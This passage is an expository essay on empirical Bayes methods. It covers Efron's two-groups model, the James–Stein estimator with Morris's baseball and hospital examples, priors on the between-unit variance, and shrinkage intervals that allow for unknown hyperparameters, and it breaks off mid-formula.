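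An analyst can allow any parameter values and still use data from other units to estimate each one, if the goal is a low average loss across all units. Robbins began with this version of the problem in 1951. Efron illustrates it with 1,500 fixed parameters, 500 of them between −1.7 and −0.7 and the rest between 0.7 and 2.7, each measured with variance 1. The raw measurements have an average squared error of 1. Someone who knew the true values, but not which unit each belonged to, could reduce the error to 0.563. Efron estimated the distribution of the values from the data alone and got 0.571. This is a frequentist result, since the parameters stay fixed.

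The average error does not show whether the estimate for a particular unit is sensible. As Efron notes, the lower group could be traffic accidents and the upper group flood claims. An insurer planning next year's rates might still value the reduction in total error, but someone estimating a single traffic risk wouldn't want flood claims in the calculation.

### Which units belong together

Units are exchangeable if relabeling them does not change their joint distribution. In practice, the analyst must have no information beyond the measurements that distinguishes one unit from another. Morris and Efron disagreed about this requirement in a 2008 exchange about testing thousands of genes at once.

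Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, analysed 6,033 genes in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 healthy men, using data from microarrays, devices that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Each gene has a z-value that measures the difference in its activity between the two groups. If the gene is null, meaning that its activity does not truly differ, its z-value follows N(0, 1).

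In the two-groups model, a gene is null with probability p₀ and non-null with probability p₁ = 1 − p₀. The z-values have density f₀ among null genes and f₁ among the others, so the density for all genes together is

m(z) = p₀f₀(z) + p₁f₁(z).

The local false discovery rate is the posterior probability that a gene with a given z-value is null:

fdr(z) = p₀f₀(z) / m(z).

As with Robbins's formula, the analyst can estimate m(z) directly from the data without specifying f₁. For example, 17 genes had z-values between 3.1 and 3.3. Efron estimated that 93% of all genes are null, so about 2.68 null genes should fall in that range. The false discovery rate there is then 2.68/17, or about 16%.

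Applying that 16% to each of the 17 genes requires exchangeability, which Efron calls the key assumption. Morris objected that it can't hold for another of Efron's examples, a comparison of how often advantaged and disadvantaged students passed mathematics tests in 3,748 California high schools, because the schools differ in size. If two schools have the same true gap between the groups but one has four times as many students in each group, the larger school's expected z-value is twice the other's. Large schools will therefore tend to be the outliers, and f₁ varies from school to school. Morris saw signs of this in the long tails of the z-values.

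Robbins's formula has the same weakness because it assumes equal exposure, so drivers insured for six months should not be grouped with drivers insured for twelve. Even when the measurements are not exchangeable, the true gaps between students, or the true accident rates, may still be. If so, a two-level model can give each unit its own sampling variance Vᵢ and shrinkage factor Vᵢ/(Vᵢ + A).

Efron's paper partially answers this. He notes that the null genes need not all have density f₀, as long as their average density is f₀, because the method controls the rate of false discoveries in a group, not each gene's probability of being a false discovery. He also gives a correction for units with different prior probabilities of being null. Suppose the average prior probability is 0.9 and a gene has a local false discovery rate of 0.40. If investigators had thought beforehand that this gene was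 equally likely to be null or non-null, the rate drops to 0.069.

The correction accounts for differences in p₀, but school size affects f₁, so Morris's objection applies to statements about individual schools. An estimate of the share of false discoveries among all flagged schools can still be valid if the null distribution is right.

Including the wrong units can also make the estimates for the others worse. In his 1983 review, Morris estimated the season batting averages of 18 baseball players from their first 45 attempts, pulling each average 67.5% of the way towards the group mean of .266. He warned against adding a nineteenth unit of a different kind, such as how often a new product succeeds or even a pitcher's batting average, because that would probably harm the estimates for both the original players and the added unit.

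As a rough calculation, suppose the product succeeds in 36 of 45 trials, a rate of .800. The group mean rises to .294, and the apparent variance between units grows so much that the shrinkage factor falls from about two thirds to about one fifth. The players' estimates go back most of the way to their noisy early averages. Pooling the product with 18 unrelated baseball players also lowers its own estimate to about .70.

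### Checking the class against the data

An analyst can test a prior by comparing the m(y) it implies with the observed data. Morris cites George Box's 1980 paper for this check. In the running example, the prior N(0, 1) implies that Y ~ N(0, 2). A measurement of 4 is 2.83 standard deviations from the mean, and a result at least that far out has a probability of about 0.5%. The analyst should doubt the prior before trusting the posterior mean of 2.

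With many units, the check can compare entire distributions. The insured drivers made 2,028 claims, an average of 0.214 per driver. If all drivers had the same accident rate, the Poisson distribution would predict about 12.5 people with three claims and fewer than one with four or more. The actual numbers were 42 and 23, so the drivers' rates must differ.

The gamma prior does much better. Once fitted, it implies about 1,288 people with one claim and 257 with two, close to the actual 1,317 and 239. But it implies only 3.3 people with five or more claims, and there were nine. If the gamma model were right, a number that high would occur less than 1% of the time. The gamma estimates for the worst drivers may therefore be too low, but nine people are too few for Robbins's formula to give reliable replacements.

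The check becomes weaker as the class grows. If Π contains N(0, A) for every A, a single measurement of 4 does not count against the class, since it is unsurprising when A is large. If Π contains every point prior, every measurement has a prior that fits it perfectly, so the data can never contradict the class.

Sampling error also hides the shape of the prior. A prior that puts half its probability on −1 and half on 1 has the same mean and variance as N(0, 1). With normal error of variance 1, the two priors give such similar distributions for Y that it takes several hundred measurements to tell them apart reliably. Efron notes more generally that with normal error, m is smooth even if the prior is not.

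He therefore tries quite smooth priors first and accepts one if the implied m fits the data reasonably well, admitting that this is subjective. Kenneth Rice and David Spiegelhalter (2008), in a comment on Efron's earlier paper, worried that less expert users could use this freedom to adjust the settings until they got the results they wanted. They also noted that, with Efron's flexible seven-parameter curve for m(z), one school could be labelled an outlier while another with a worse result was not. They proposed a simpler class in which the local false discovery rate can only fall as z moves away from the centre, and it gave results close to Efron's on the same data. For smaller data sets, where it seems impossible to estimate m reliably, they favour informative priors.

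A good fit also can't show that the units belong together. A prior with two peaks could fit Efron's 1,500 measurements very well even if one peak came from traffic accidents and the other from floods, because the check ignores the labels. An analyst who has the labels can fit each group separately and compare the estimated priors, though each prior is then estimated from fewer units.

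## Building estimates by Bayesian reasoning

Suppose an analyst has k comparable units, each with one measurement Yᵢ ~ N(θᵢ, V), where V is known. Π contains every model in which the θᵢ come independently from N(μ, A), with μ and A unknown. The analyst can use Bayesian reasoning to build an estimate for this class by working out what someone who knew μ and A would report, then replacing the unknown quantities with estimates from the data.

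### From the posterior mean to the James–Stein estimator

If μ and A are known, Bayes' theorem multiplies the density of the measurement by the density of the parameter. Leaving out constants, the product for one unit is

exp{ −(Y − θ)²/(2V) − (θ − μ)²/(2A) }.

The exponent is quadratic in θ, so the posterior is normal and its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives (Y − θ)/V = (θ − μ)/A, and solving for θ gives (AY + Vμ)/(V + A). With the shrinkage factor B = V/(V + A), this becomes

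E(θ | Y) = (1 − B)Y + Bμ.

The posterior variance is V(1 − B). In the running example, B is 0.5. If the measurement noise is much larger than the spread of the true values, B is close to 1 and the estimate stays near μ.

An analyst who doesn't know μ and A can estimate them from the measurements, because each Yᵢ varies around μ with variance V + A. The group mean Ȳ estimates μ. If S is the sum of the squared deviations (Yᵢ − Ȳ)², then S/(V + A) has a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of k − 1 independent squared standard normal variables. The mean of this distribution is k − 1, so S/(k − 1) estimates V + A, and the obvious estimate of B is (k − 1)V/S.

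That estimate is too large on average, by 13% with 18 units and by a factor of two with five. It depends on the reciprocal of S, and an unusually small S raises the reciprocal more than an equally unusual large S lowers it. The reciprocal of a chi-squared variable with n degrees of freedom averages 1/(n − 2), not 1/n. Here n is k − 1, so the estimate (k − 3)V/S averages exactly B.

The analyst can also shrink towards a regression prediction with r fitted coefficients, each of which uses up one degree of freedom. The unbiased estimate of B is then (k − r − 2)V/S, where r is 0 for a target fixed in advance and 1 for the group mean. Substituting the group mean and this estimate into the posterior mean gives the James–Stein estimator:

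θ̂ᵢ = Ȳ + (1 − (k − 3)V/S)(Yᵢ − Ȳ).

Morris gives its risk conditional on the hyperparameters, averaging over both θ and the data. For every unit it is

V(1 − B) + ((r + 2)/k)VB = V(1 − ((k − r − 2)/k)B).

Someone who knew the hyperparameters would have a risk of V(1 − B), and estimating them adds ((r + 2)/k)VB. If k is at least r + 3, the total is below V, the risk of the raw measurement, for every μ and A.

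### Eighteen baseball players

The 18 baseball players in Morris's review come from a 1975 paper he wrote with Efron. Their batting averages over the first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season ran from .156 to .400. Together they had 215 hits in 810 at-bats, a mean of .265, which Morris gives as .266.

The binomial formula gives a sampling variance V of .265 × .735/45 = 0.00433, so a single average has a standard error of .066. The sum of squared deviations S is 0.0824. If all 18 players had the same ability, chance would produce an S of about 17V, or 0.0737, so most of the spread looks like luck. The James–Stein estimate of the shrinkage factor B is 15 × 0.00433/0.0824 = 0.79. Morris used a modified estimate, 0.675, which shrinks less and gives a risk of V(1 − (15/18) × 0.675), or about 0.44V.

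The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* lists the players' averages over the rest of the season, about 370 at-bats each. The table shows six of the players.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Estimate, B = 0.79 | Estimate, B = 0.675 | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .294 | .309 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .289 | .302 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .280 | .287 | .222 |
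| Swoboda | .244 | .261 | .259 | .230 |
| Munson | .178 | .247 | .237 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .242 | .230 | .200 |

Over all 18 players, the total squared error of the James–Stein estimates was 28% of that of the early averages, or 30% with Morris's 0.675. For 16 players, both versions were closer to the later average than the early average was. The other two, Swoboda and Rodriguez, had started the season near their later averages.

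The error with B = 0.675 was about 0.29V per player, well below the predicted 0.44V. The prediction is an average over many hypothetical seasons, and this season was favorable. The group's mean over the rest of the season was again .265, so the estimated target was almost exactly right. The example also gives little evidence about how best to choose B, because predicting .265 for every player would have left 32% of the error, only slightly more than either shrinkage rule.

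Morris also reviewed larger applications of shrinkage to census incomes, insurance rates, law school admissions and fire alarms, and reported that it predicted new data better than the traditional method in each case.

### A guarantee for the total and a guarantee for each unit

The risk formula assumes that the parameters come from a normal distribution. Charles Stein's result, which shocked statisticians in the 1950s, does not. For any fixed θ, the James–Stein estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the raw measurements if k is at least 3 when shrinking toward a fixed target, or at least 4 when shrinking toward the group mean. Stein and his student Willard James wrote their papers from an entirely frequentist point of view.

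The proof is short for a target of 0 and V = 1. Consider the estimate Yᵢ − cYᵢ/S, where S is now the sum of the Yᵢ² and c is a constant to be chosen. Integration by parts with the normal density shows that the average of (Yᵢ − θᵢ)h(Y) equals the average of the derivative of h with respect to Yᵢ. Taking h = Yᵢ/S, the derivatives for the k units add up to (k − 2)/S. Expanding the squared errors then gives a total risk of

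k − [2c(k − 2) − c²] E(1/S).

The raw measurements have a total risk of k. The bracket is positive for every c between 0 and 2(k − 2), so any such c lowers the risk, whatever θ is. The best choice is c = k − 2, the same constant that makes the estimate of B unbiased. With this choice, the total risk is 2 when every θᵢ is 0, however many units there are. The improvement shrinks towards zero as the θᵢ move away from the target.

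James–Stein estimation can increase the error for an individual unit even when it lowers the total. The textbook chapter simulates ten parameters, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Across 1,000 simulations, James–Stein lowered the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and had a lower error than the raw measurement for each of the nine. For the tenth, its average squared error was 2.04, against 1.08 for the raw measurement.

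The loss can be much larger with more units. Suppose 99 parameters are 0 and one is 10, with V = 1. The total risk falls from 100 to about 51, but the outlier's risk rises from 1 to about 25, because the other 99 units raise the estimate of B to about one half.

No estimator can avoid this problem at every θ. In one dimension, the raw measurement is an admissible estimate of its parameter, so any rule that does better at some values of θ must do worse at others. Morris and Lysy describe Stein's result as a trade between components, in which the gains on some outweigh the losses on the rest.

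With only the hyperparameters fixed, the same trade benefits every unit on average. Each θᵢ is a draw from N(μ, A), so every unit is equally likely to be an outlier, and extreme outliers are rare. Averaged over those draws, each unit gets an equal share of the total gain. But this average gain doesn't apply to a hospital already known to be exceptional.

One compromise protects outliers by limiting how far an estimate can move from its measurement. In the baseball example, a limit of one standard error would change Clemente's prediction from .294 to .334 and lose only about 10% of the overall advantage of pooling.

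### When errors do not count equally

Stein's total gives every unit's squared error the same weight. Morris concedes that the result fails if the weight on even one unit is twice the average of the others. For a fixed target, the calculation above shows that the result holds only if the largest weight is at most 2(k − 1)/k times the average of the others, or 1.8 times with ten units. Beyond that limit, a large enough outlier in the heavily weighted unit makes the weighted total larger than with the raw measurements.

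For any given set of weights, some shrinkage estimator beats the raw measurements, but which one depends on the weights. Morris and Lysy doubt that hospital administrators would agree on the weights, since an error about a children's hospital or a remote one may matter more than an error about another hospital. Only the raw measurements are minimax for every set of weights. Morris concludes that Stein's estimator improves on them only by using additional information, which in the frequentist case is the correct loss function. When only the hyperparameters are fixed, the weights matter much less, because every unit's risk falls.

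When sampling variances are unequal, as with schools of different sizes, each unit needs its own shrinkage factor, so that noisier measurements shrink more. Morris used this approach to estimate the true ability of Ty Cobb, the baseball player with the highest career batting average, in each of his 24 seasons. He shrank the season averages 56% to 79% of the way towards a quadratic curve fitted to Cobb's career. Cobb hit .420 in 1911, his best season, and the estimate for that year is .392.

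Requiring a guarantee at every θ for the unweighted total reverses the pattern. Morris and Lysy compare two estimators on 31 New York hospitals, using an index of success in coronary bypass surgery whose state average is about zero. One is a minimax estimator that Malcolm Hudson and James Berger devised independently, and the other puts a flat prior on A.

| Hospital | Patients | Shrinkage, minimax estimator | Shrinkage, flat prior on A |
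|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 8% | 93% |
| 26 | 729 | 87% | 58% |
| 31 | 1,340 | 100% | 44% |

The minimax estimator leaves the noisiest result almost unchanged and moves the most reliable one all the way to the state average. Hospital 26, whose index was almost three standard errors below average, then looks nearly normal. The estimator's guarantee about total error still holds, but no regulator would want to publish the individual estimates. Morris and Lysy attribute this to the criterion rather than the mathematics, and prefer to test procedures with the hyperparameters fixed.

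### A prior for the variance between units

The remaining difficulty is estimating A. Most software uses maximum likelihood, which often gives exactly zero because A cannot be negative and the measurements may vary no more than expected by chance. Morris and Tang (2011), in *Estimating Random Effects via Adjustment for Density Maximization*, show that with a known mean this happens more than half the time when A is at most 2V/(3k). With ten units, it still happens about 11% of the time when A equals V.

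If the estimated variance between units is zero, B equals 1 and every unit gets the same estimate. The posterior variance V(1 − B) is then also zero, as if the analyst were certain that the units do not differ. Few doctors would believe that ten hospitals do not differ, even if the data are consistent with it.

A Bayesian avoids the problem by putting a prior on A and averaging over its possible values. The simplest choice is a flat prior, which gives equal density to every A from zero upwards. It is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite, but it produces a proper posterior when k is at least r + 3. For a fixed target, the posterior mean of B is

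((k − 2)V/S) × P(χ²ₖ ≤ S/V) / P(χ²ₖ₋₂ ≤ S/V),

where χ²ₖ is a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom. With r fitted coefficients, k − r replaces k. The ratio of probabilities is always below 1, so this estimate is smaller than James and Stein's. It also never exceeds (k − 2)/k, however small S is. For the baseball data it gives 0.67, in line with Morris's modified value of 0.675.

When the target is 0, the flat prior on A implies a prior on the θᵢ, found by integrating their N(0, A) densities over A. Its density is proportional to 1/‖θ‖^(k−2), where ‖θ‖ is the distance of the vector (θ₁, …, θₖ) from 0. This is Stein's harmonic prior, called harmonic because, away from the origin, its value at any point equals its average over a small sphere around that point. Stein proved that, with equal variances, the resulting estimator is admissible and, for every θ, its total risk is no higher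 than that of the raw measurements.

Morris and Lysy give several reasons for choosing this prior. It contains little information about A, and its form does not depend on the units of measurement. Among scale-free priors that give admissible estimators, it shrinks least. It also gives conservative estimates of accuracy. For ten of the hospitals with similar caseloads, the posterior estimate of total squared error is 4.85, while an unbiased frequentist estimate of the same risk is 3.48.

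They also connect it to the James–Stein estimator, which results exactly if A is uniform from −V upwards. Removing the impossible negative variances leaves the flat prior. Fuentes and Casella (2011), in *Discussion of “Estimating Random Effects via Adjustment for Density Maximization”*, object that the calculation is invalid because the implied prior on θ is infinite when A is negative. The calculation is therefore only a clue to why the James–Stein estimator shrinks too much when S is small.

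The density 1/A looks vague and is a standard prior for an unknown variance in other problems, but here it puts so much weight near A = 0 that the posterior gives B = 1 whatever the data are.

With unequal variances, the posterior mean of B requires numerical integration for each unit. Morris and Tang replace this with adjustment for density maximization, a method about as simple as maximum likelihood. It approximates the posterior of B by a beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1. Multiplying a beta density by B(1 − B) moves its peak to its mean, so maximizing the adjusted density gives the approximate mean. Under a flat prior on A, the density of B is proportional to L(A)/B², where L is the likelihood. Multiplying by B(1 − B) gives L(A)(1 − B)/B. Since (1 − B)/B equals A/V, the analyst maximizes A × L(A) instead of L(A).

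That product is zero at A = 0, so its maximum always lies above zero. Morris and Tang give an example with ten units, a known mean and S = 8V. Maximum likelihood gives A = 0, while the adjusted likelihood peaks at A = 0.64V. The table compares the shrinkage factors from four methods.

| Method | Ten hospitals (S = 11.62V) | Baseball (S = 19.03V) | Ten units (S = 8V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.86 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
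| James–Stein | 0.69 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Flat prior on A, exact | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Density-maximization adjustment | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The adjustment shrinks slightly less than the exact calculation. Fuentes and Casella show that with equal variances its total risk never exceeds that of the raw measurements, but that the exact flat-prior estimator has lower risk than the adjustment at every θ. The adjustment is easier to calculate but a little less accurate.

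### What the complete class theorem adds

Two discussants of Morris and Tang's paper called its procedures "essentially Bayesian". In *Rejoinder*, Morris (2011) worried that the label might put frequentists off. He argued that frequentists have to accept any procedure that does better for all values of the unknown parameters, however it was built, and that they cannot avoid Bayesian constructions anyway, because every admissible procedure is essentially Bayesian.

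The second reply rests on the complete class theorem. In its simplest form, the theorem assumes that θ has finitely many possible values, that the analyst may choose between procedures at random, and that the set of achievable risks is bounded below and includes its lower boundary. Every admissible procedure is then a Bayes procedure, meaning it minimizes average risk under some prior. For any procedure that is not Bayes, there is another with no higher risk at any θ and lower risk at some θ.

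The case where θ has two possible values shows why. Each procedure has two risks, r₀ and r₁, so it corresponds to a point in a plane. Tossing a coin to choose between two procedures gives a point on the line joining them, so the achievable points form a convex region. An admissible procedure lies on the lower-left edge, where reducing one risk means increasing the other. A straight line can touch the region at that point without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives nonnegative weights w₀ and w₁ for which the procedure minimizes w₀r₀ + w₁r₁. These weights form a prior once they are scaled to add up to 1.

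When θ has infinitely many possible values, the theorem needs further conditions, and the prior may have to be improper. For normal means under squared error, Lawrence Brown proved in 1971 that every admissible estimator is the posterior mean under some proper or improper prior.

The James–Stein estimator is not a posterior mean under any prior, so another estimator must dominate it. If S is less than (k − 2)V, its shrinkage factor exceeds 1 and the estimates overshoot the target. Capping the factor at 1 lowers the risk, but the capped estimator is still inadmissible because the cap puts a kink in it, and admissible estimators in this problem must be smooth functions of the data.

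The theorem doesn't determine which prior to use, and some priors give terrible estimates. An analyst who ignores the data and predicts .400 for every baseball player is using a point prior. This estimate is admissible because, like the earlier rule that always answers 3, it has zero risk when it happens to be right. For the 18 players, it would have had more than four times the total squared error of the early averages, which are inadmissible. Admissibility only rules out procedures that could be improved at some θ without getting worse at any other, so an admissible procedure may still be far worse than an inadmissible one at the values of θ that occur.

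Berger and Strawderman (1996), in *Choice of Hierarchical Priors*, note that proper priors automatically give admissible procedures here, but improper priors may not. For example, a flat prior on every θᵢ, which might seem the natural way to express ignorance, gives posterior means equal to the raw measurements. Stein showed that these are inadmissible for three or more units, so in this case a frequentist calculation gives a Bayesian a reason to avoid the prior.

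The flat prior on A fails the same test when the analyst also has to estimate the target, μ, as when shrinking the baseball averages towards their group mean. Berger and Strawderman show that if μ has a flat prior too, the resulting estimator is inadmissible for three or more units. They recommend a prior density for A proportional to 1/(V + A), which gives an admissible estimator in this case. For the baseball data, this prior raises the shrinkage factor from 0.67 to 0.72 and lowers Clemente's estimate from .309 to .303.

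Morris writes that he chose the flat prior for its performance in repeated sampling, not for Bayesian or subjective reasons. Berger and Strawderman report a more general suggestion, that priors on the boundary of admissibility are particularly attractive defaults. The flat prior on A lies on that boundary when the target is known, but when the mean is unknown, the boundary moves to a density that falls off like 1/√A for large A. Morris proposed 1/√A to Berger and Strawderman, who thought it quite reasonable but preferred 1/(V + A), mainly for simplicity, since it also works when the analyst fits two coefficients.

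## Building intervals that allow for unknown hyperparameters

An estimate needs a measure of its error, and the James–Stein estimator had no accepted one when Morris reviewed the field in 1983. If μ and A are known, the problem is easy. The posterior for each θ is normal with variance V(1 − B), so the 95% interval is

(1 − B)Y + Bμ ± 1.96 × √(V(1 − B)).

Most early attempts at intervals used the plug-in method, which replaces μ and B in this formula with estimates. The interval is sound with thousands of units, because the estimates are then almost exact, but it is too narrow with ten or twenty.

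### What the plug-in interval leaves out

Suppose the analyst puts a top-level prior on μ and A. The posterior variance of one parameter then splits into two parts:

Var(θ | data) = E[V(1 − B) | data] + Var[(1 − B)Y + Bμ | data].

The term V(1 − B) is the variance that would remain if μ and A were known, averaged here over their plausible values. The other part measures how much the estimate would vary as μ and A range over those values. The plug-in method approximates the average of V(1 − B) and omits the other part, treating μ and A as known exactly.

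The loss of coverage is greatest when the estimate of A is zero, because the interval then has no width and cannot contain θ. In the earlier example of ten units with A equal to V, maximum likelihood estimates A as zero about 11% of the time, so a nominal 95% interval contains θ at most about 89% of the time. If A is so small that the estimate is zero more than half the time, coverage must be below 50%.

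Such estimates are common in practice. Lahiri and Pramanik (2011), in another discussion of Morris and Tang's paper, estimated the share of school-age children in poverty in the US states. The standard estimate of A was 1.7 with the 1993 data and zero with the 1997 data. A plug-in interval for 1997 would assume that every state lies exactly on the regression line. With a flat prior on A, the posterior mean of California's shrinkage factor was 0.68, which leaves about a third of its sampling variance before allowing for uncertainty about A.

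The same problem is more common in models with more hyperparameters. Chung, Gelman and colleagues (2015) simulated groups that differed in both intercept and slope in *Weakly Informative Prior for Point Estimation of Covariance Matrices in Hierarchical Models*. Maximum likelihood gave a zero variance or a perfect correlation in 72% to 87% of the data sets with five groups, and in more than 40% of those with ten.

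Chung and colleagues accept that plugging in estimates understates the uncertainty, but they keep the approach because the software is fast and many users don't want to commit to a full Bayesian analysis. They add a weak prior that pushes the estimate away from zero. With only one variance to estimate, this amounts to multiplying the likelihood by √A. Lahiri and Pramanik suggest the same factor because, in their simulations, it usually gives less biased shrinkage factors than Morris and Tang's factor of A. Either factor prevents intervals of zero width, but the analyst still plugs in a single value, so the intervals leave out the variation in the estimate.

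### Morris's formula, term by term

Morris proposed the interval θ̂ ± 1.96s, where θ̂ is the shrinkage estimate and

s² = V(1 − ((k − r)/k)B̂) + v(Y − Ȳ)², with v = 2B̂²/(k − r − 2).

Here B̂ is the estimate of B and r is the number of fitted coefficients, which is 1 when shrinking towards the group mean.

The factor (k − r)/k allows for not knowing μ. If A is known and μ has a flat prior, the posterior for μ is normal around Ȳ with variance (V + A)/k. The estimate contains Bμ, so uncertainty about μ adds B²(V + A)/k to the variance of θ. Since B = V/(V + A), this equals VB/k. Adding it to V(1 − B) gives V(1 − ((k − 1)/k)B), the first term of the formula with r = 1.

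The other term allows for uncertainty about B. The estimate is Y − B̂(Y − Ȳ), so an error in B̂ shifts it by that error times the unit's distance from the group mean. A unit at the mean is unaffected, and the added variance grows with the square of the distance. The intervals are therefore wider for extreme observations, and a plot of their limits against Y bows outward at both ends.

The value of v has both a Bayesian and a frequentist justification. Under the prior that leads to the James–Stein estimator, with A uniform from −V upwards, the posterior of B is a gamma distribution with variance 2B̂²/(k − r − 2). The same quantity is an unbiased estimate of the variance of the James–Stein B̂ in repeated sampling with the hyperparameters fixed.

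Averaged over the units, s² is at most V(1 − ((k − r − 2)/k)B̂), which is below V, so the root mean square width of the intervals is smaller than the classical width for every data set. Individual intervals can still be wider than necessary. Morris's B̂ never exceeds (k − r − 2)/(k − r), so s² never falls below V(r + 2)/k. If r is 1 and A is zero, someone who knew that A was zero would use a variance of V/k, a third of that minimum. Morris called the excess width for small A the only flaw in the intervals. He had mathematical and numerical evidence that coverage reaches the nominal level for every μ and A, but no formal proof.

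### The baseball intervals

For the 18 baseball players, with V = 0.00433 and B̂ = 0.675, the term V(1 − B̂) is 32.5% of V. Not knowing μ adds 3.75% of V for every player. The formula gives v = 0.061, but it allows for values of B above 1, which are impossible. The exact calculation, with a flat prior on A ≥ 0, gives about 0.033. The table uses this smaller figure, which is consistent with Morris's published intervals.

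| Player | First 45 at-bats | Variance added by not knowing B | Total variance | Half-width of 95% interval | Half-width, plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swoboda | .244 | 0.3% of V | 37% of V | .078 | .074 |
| Munson | .178 | 5.9% of V | 42% of V | .084 | .074 |
| Clemente | .400 | 14.0% of V | 50% of V | .091 | .074 |

The classical intervals had a half-width of .129 for every player and covered the true averages of 17 of the 18. Morris's 95% intervals were 37% shorter and covered all 18.

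Thurman Munson, later a perennial all-star, started the season badly. His true average was .318 by Morris's figures. The classical interval, centred on his poor start, ran from .046 to .304 and excluded that value. The empirical Bayes interval was shorter, from .152 to .320, and included it. A plug-in interval with the same B̂ would have run from about .163 to .310 and excluded it.

With the maximum likelihood estimate of B, 0.89, the plug-in intervals extend only about .042 either side of each player's estimate. They miss four of the six players whose later averages appear in the previous section: Clemente, Johnstone, Munson and Alvis. This test is slightly unfair to the intervals because an average over about 370 at-bats has a standard error of about .023, but that is much too small to explain so many misses.

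Covering 18 out of 18 is weaker evidence for Morris's intervals than it sounds. A method with only 90% coverage would cover all 18 about 15% of the time if the outcomes were independent, which they aren't, because all 18 intervals use the same Ȳ and B̂.

The intervals also depend on an assumption that the classical ones do not need, and Morris wanted the wording to show it. He suggested first stating the assumption that the 18 players are a random sample from a population with normally distributed batting abilities, and then claiming 95% "EB" (empirical Bayes) confidence that Munson's average lies between .152 and .320. Random sampling justifies treating the players as exchangeable. Without it, the claim can be badly wrong for a player known to be unlike the others.

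Morris used a version of these standard errors for unequal sampling variances to ask whether Ty Cobb was ever a true .400 hitter. The probability for a single season was highest in 1911, at 34%. Combining all 24 seasons gave an 88% chance that he was a true .400 hitter in at least one of them, or 84% with a more flexible career curve. This calculation treats the seasons as independent, although they share one estimated curve and one estimated A.

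### Efron and Morris on Bayesian intervals

In their 2008 exchange, Morris and Efron also disagreed about how far to trust this kind of reasoning. They were discussing a simulation in Efron's paper on the two-groups model. Efron generated 10,000 true effects, 90% of them exactly zero and the rest drawn from N(−3, 1), and measured each with normal error of variance 1. A false discovery rate procedure then selected the 566 cases with z-values of −2.77 or below.

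Efron compared two kinds of interval for the selected effects. The frequentist intervals used a method by Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli, which keeps the expected share of selected intervals that miss the true effect at or below 5%. Each interval was z ± 2.77, and 17 of the 566 (3%) missed, within the limit. But Efron called the intervals "frighteningly wide", and they were badly centred. For the most negative z-values, every true effect lay in the upper half of its interval.

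The Bayesian intervals used the prior that had generated the data. If a case is not null, its posterior is normal with mean (z − 3)/2 and variance 1/2, so the 95% interval is (z − 3)/2 ± 1.39, half as wide as the frequentist one. At z = −2.77, the frequentist interval runs from −5.54 to 0. The Bayesian analysis gives a 25% probability that the effect is exactly zero and, if it is not, an interval from −4.27 to −1.49. Efron thought that the frequentist intervals were so wide mainly because they used one connected range to cover both the null and non-null possibilities.

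In the published paper, Efron wrote that Bayes' rule is not easily available in most practical problems because the analyst has to estimate the prior. This means working back from noisy z-values to the distribution of the true effects. The process, called deconvolution, is notoriously difficult, and Efron had not found a stable general algorithm for it. His point is narrower than the claim Morris read in his conclusion, that Bayesian intervals cannot be trusted.

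Morris replied that he had needed Bayesian reasoning to understand how to build intervals with good frequency properties. He argued that the frequentist intervals were too wide because their centres move one for one with z, whereas the true effects regress towards their mean, with a slope nearer one half. He also said that intervals should widen with distance from the group mean once they allow for estimated hyperparameters. In Efron's plot the effect would be too small to see, because with 1,000 units and B = 0.5 it adds less than 1% to the width of an interval three standard deviations from the group mean.

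Morris's own example was a 1997 comparison he published with Cindy Christiansen. They simulated how often six kinds of nominal 95% interval covered the true success rates of 15 hospitals, using Poisson data like those from heart transplant hospitals. The two Bayesian kinds covered the true rate 95% of the time or nearly so. The other four, based on maximum likelihood and related multilevel techniques, covered it only 60% to 90% of the time.

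Efron's simulation shows that intervals can meet a frequentist guarantee and still be much less informative than they could be. Its Bayesian intervals are an ideal, because they use a prior that no analyst would have. Morris's example is closer to practice, because the hyperparameters are unknown and there are few units. It supports allowing for uncertainty about the hyperparameters, but it uses a parametric model and gives little evidence about priors with a spike at zero.

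Applying a normal prior to Efron's data shows how much this matters. The true effects have mean −0.3 and variance 0.91, and an analyst could estimate both almost exactly from 10,000 cases. The resulting interval is 0.48z − 0.16 ± 1.35. By direct calculation, it covers about 94% of all the effects but only about 47% of the nonzero effects, which are the ones investigators want to find. Morris would not have recommended this interval here, since he wrote that with 1,000 observations it makes sense to estimate the prior without assuming normality.

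In his rejoinder, Efron said that he had hoped to develop an empirical Bayes method for such models, but that the effort "foundered on practical difficulties", again because of deconvolution. He also found it hard to imagine a parametric form that would be satisfactory in general. He did not address whether Bayesian intervals can be trusted. The two men disagreed less about Bayes' theorem than about whether the data can supply a usable prior. The data can do so for 15 hospitals and a plausible parametric family, but Efron had not found a reliable way to estimate a prior of unknown shape from thousands of genes.

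### A prior chosen to meet several goals

Morris wrote that Bayesian intervals will pass frequentist tests only if the analyst finds "frequency-friendly" priors for the hyperparameters. In *Multi-Goal Prior Selection*, Hirose and Lahiri (2019) calculate such a prior by starting with a good classical method and working out which prior on A would make a Bayesian analysis agree with it.

Their model has m areas, each with its own sampling variance Vᵢ, and shrinks each measurement towards a regression prediction. The classical method estimates A by maximizing the likelihood times an adjustment factor, which they choose so that the estimated shrinkage factors are nearly unbiased and always below 1. They then require the posterior to match the classical results in five ways:

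- The posterior mean of each shrinkage factor equals the classical estimate.
- The posterior variance of each shrinkage factor equals the sampling variance of that estimate.
- The posterior mean of each θᵢ equals the classical prediction.
- The posterior variance of each θᵢ equals an estimate of the prediction's mean squared error from a series expansion.
- It also equals an estimate from the parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data sets from the fitted model.

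Each match has to hold up to differences that shrink faster than 1/m. The requirement on the shrinkage factor gives a differential equation for the logarithm of the prior, and its solution is

πᵢ(A) ∝ (A + Vᵢ)² × Σ 1/(A + Vⱼ)²,

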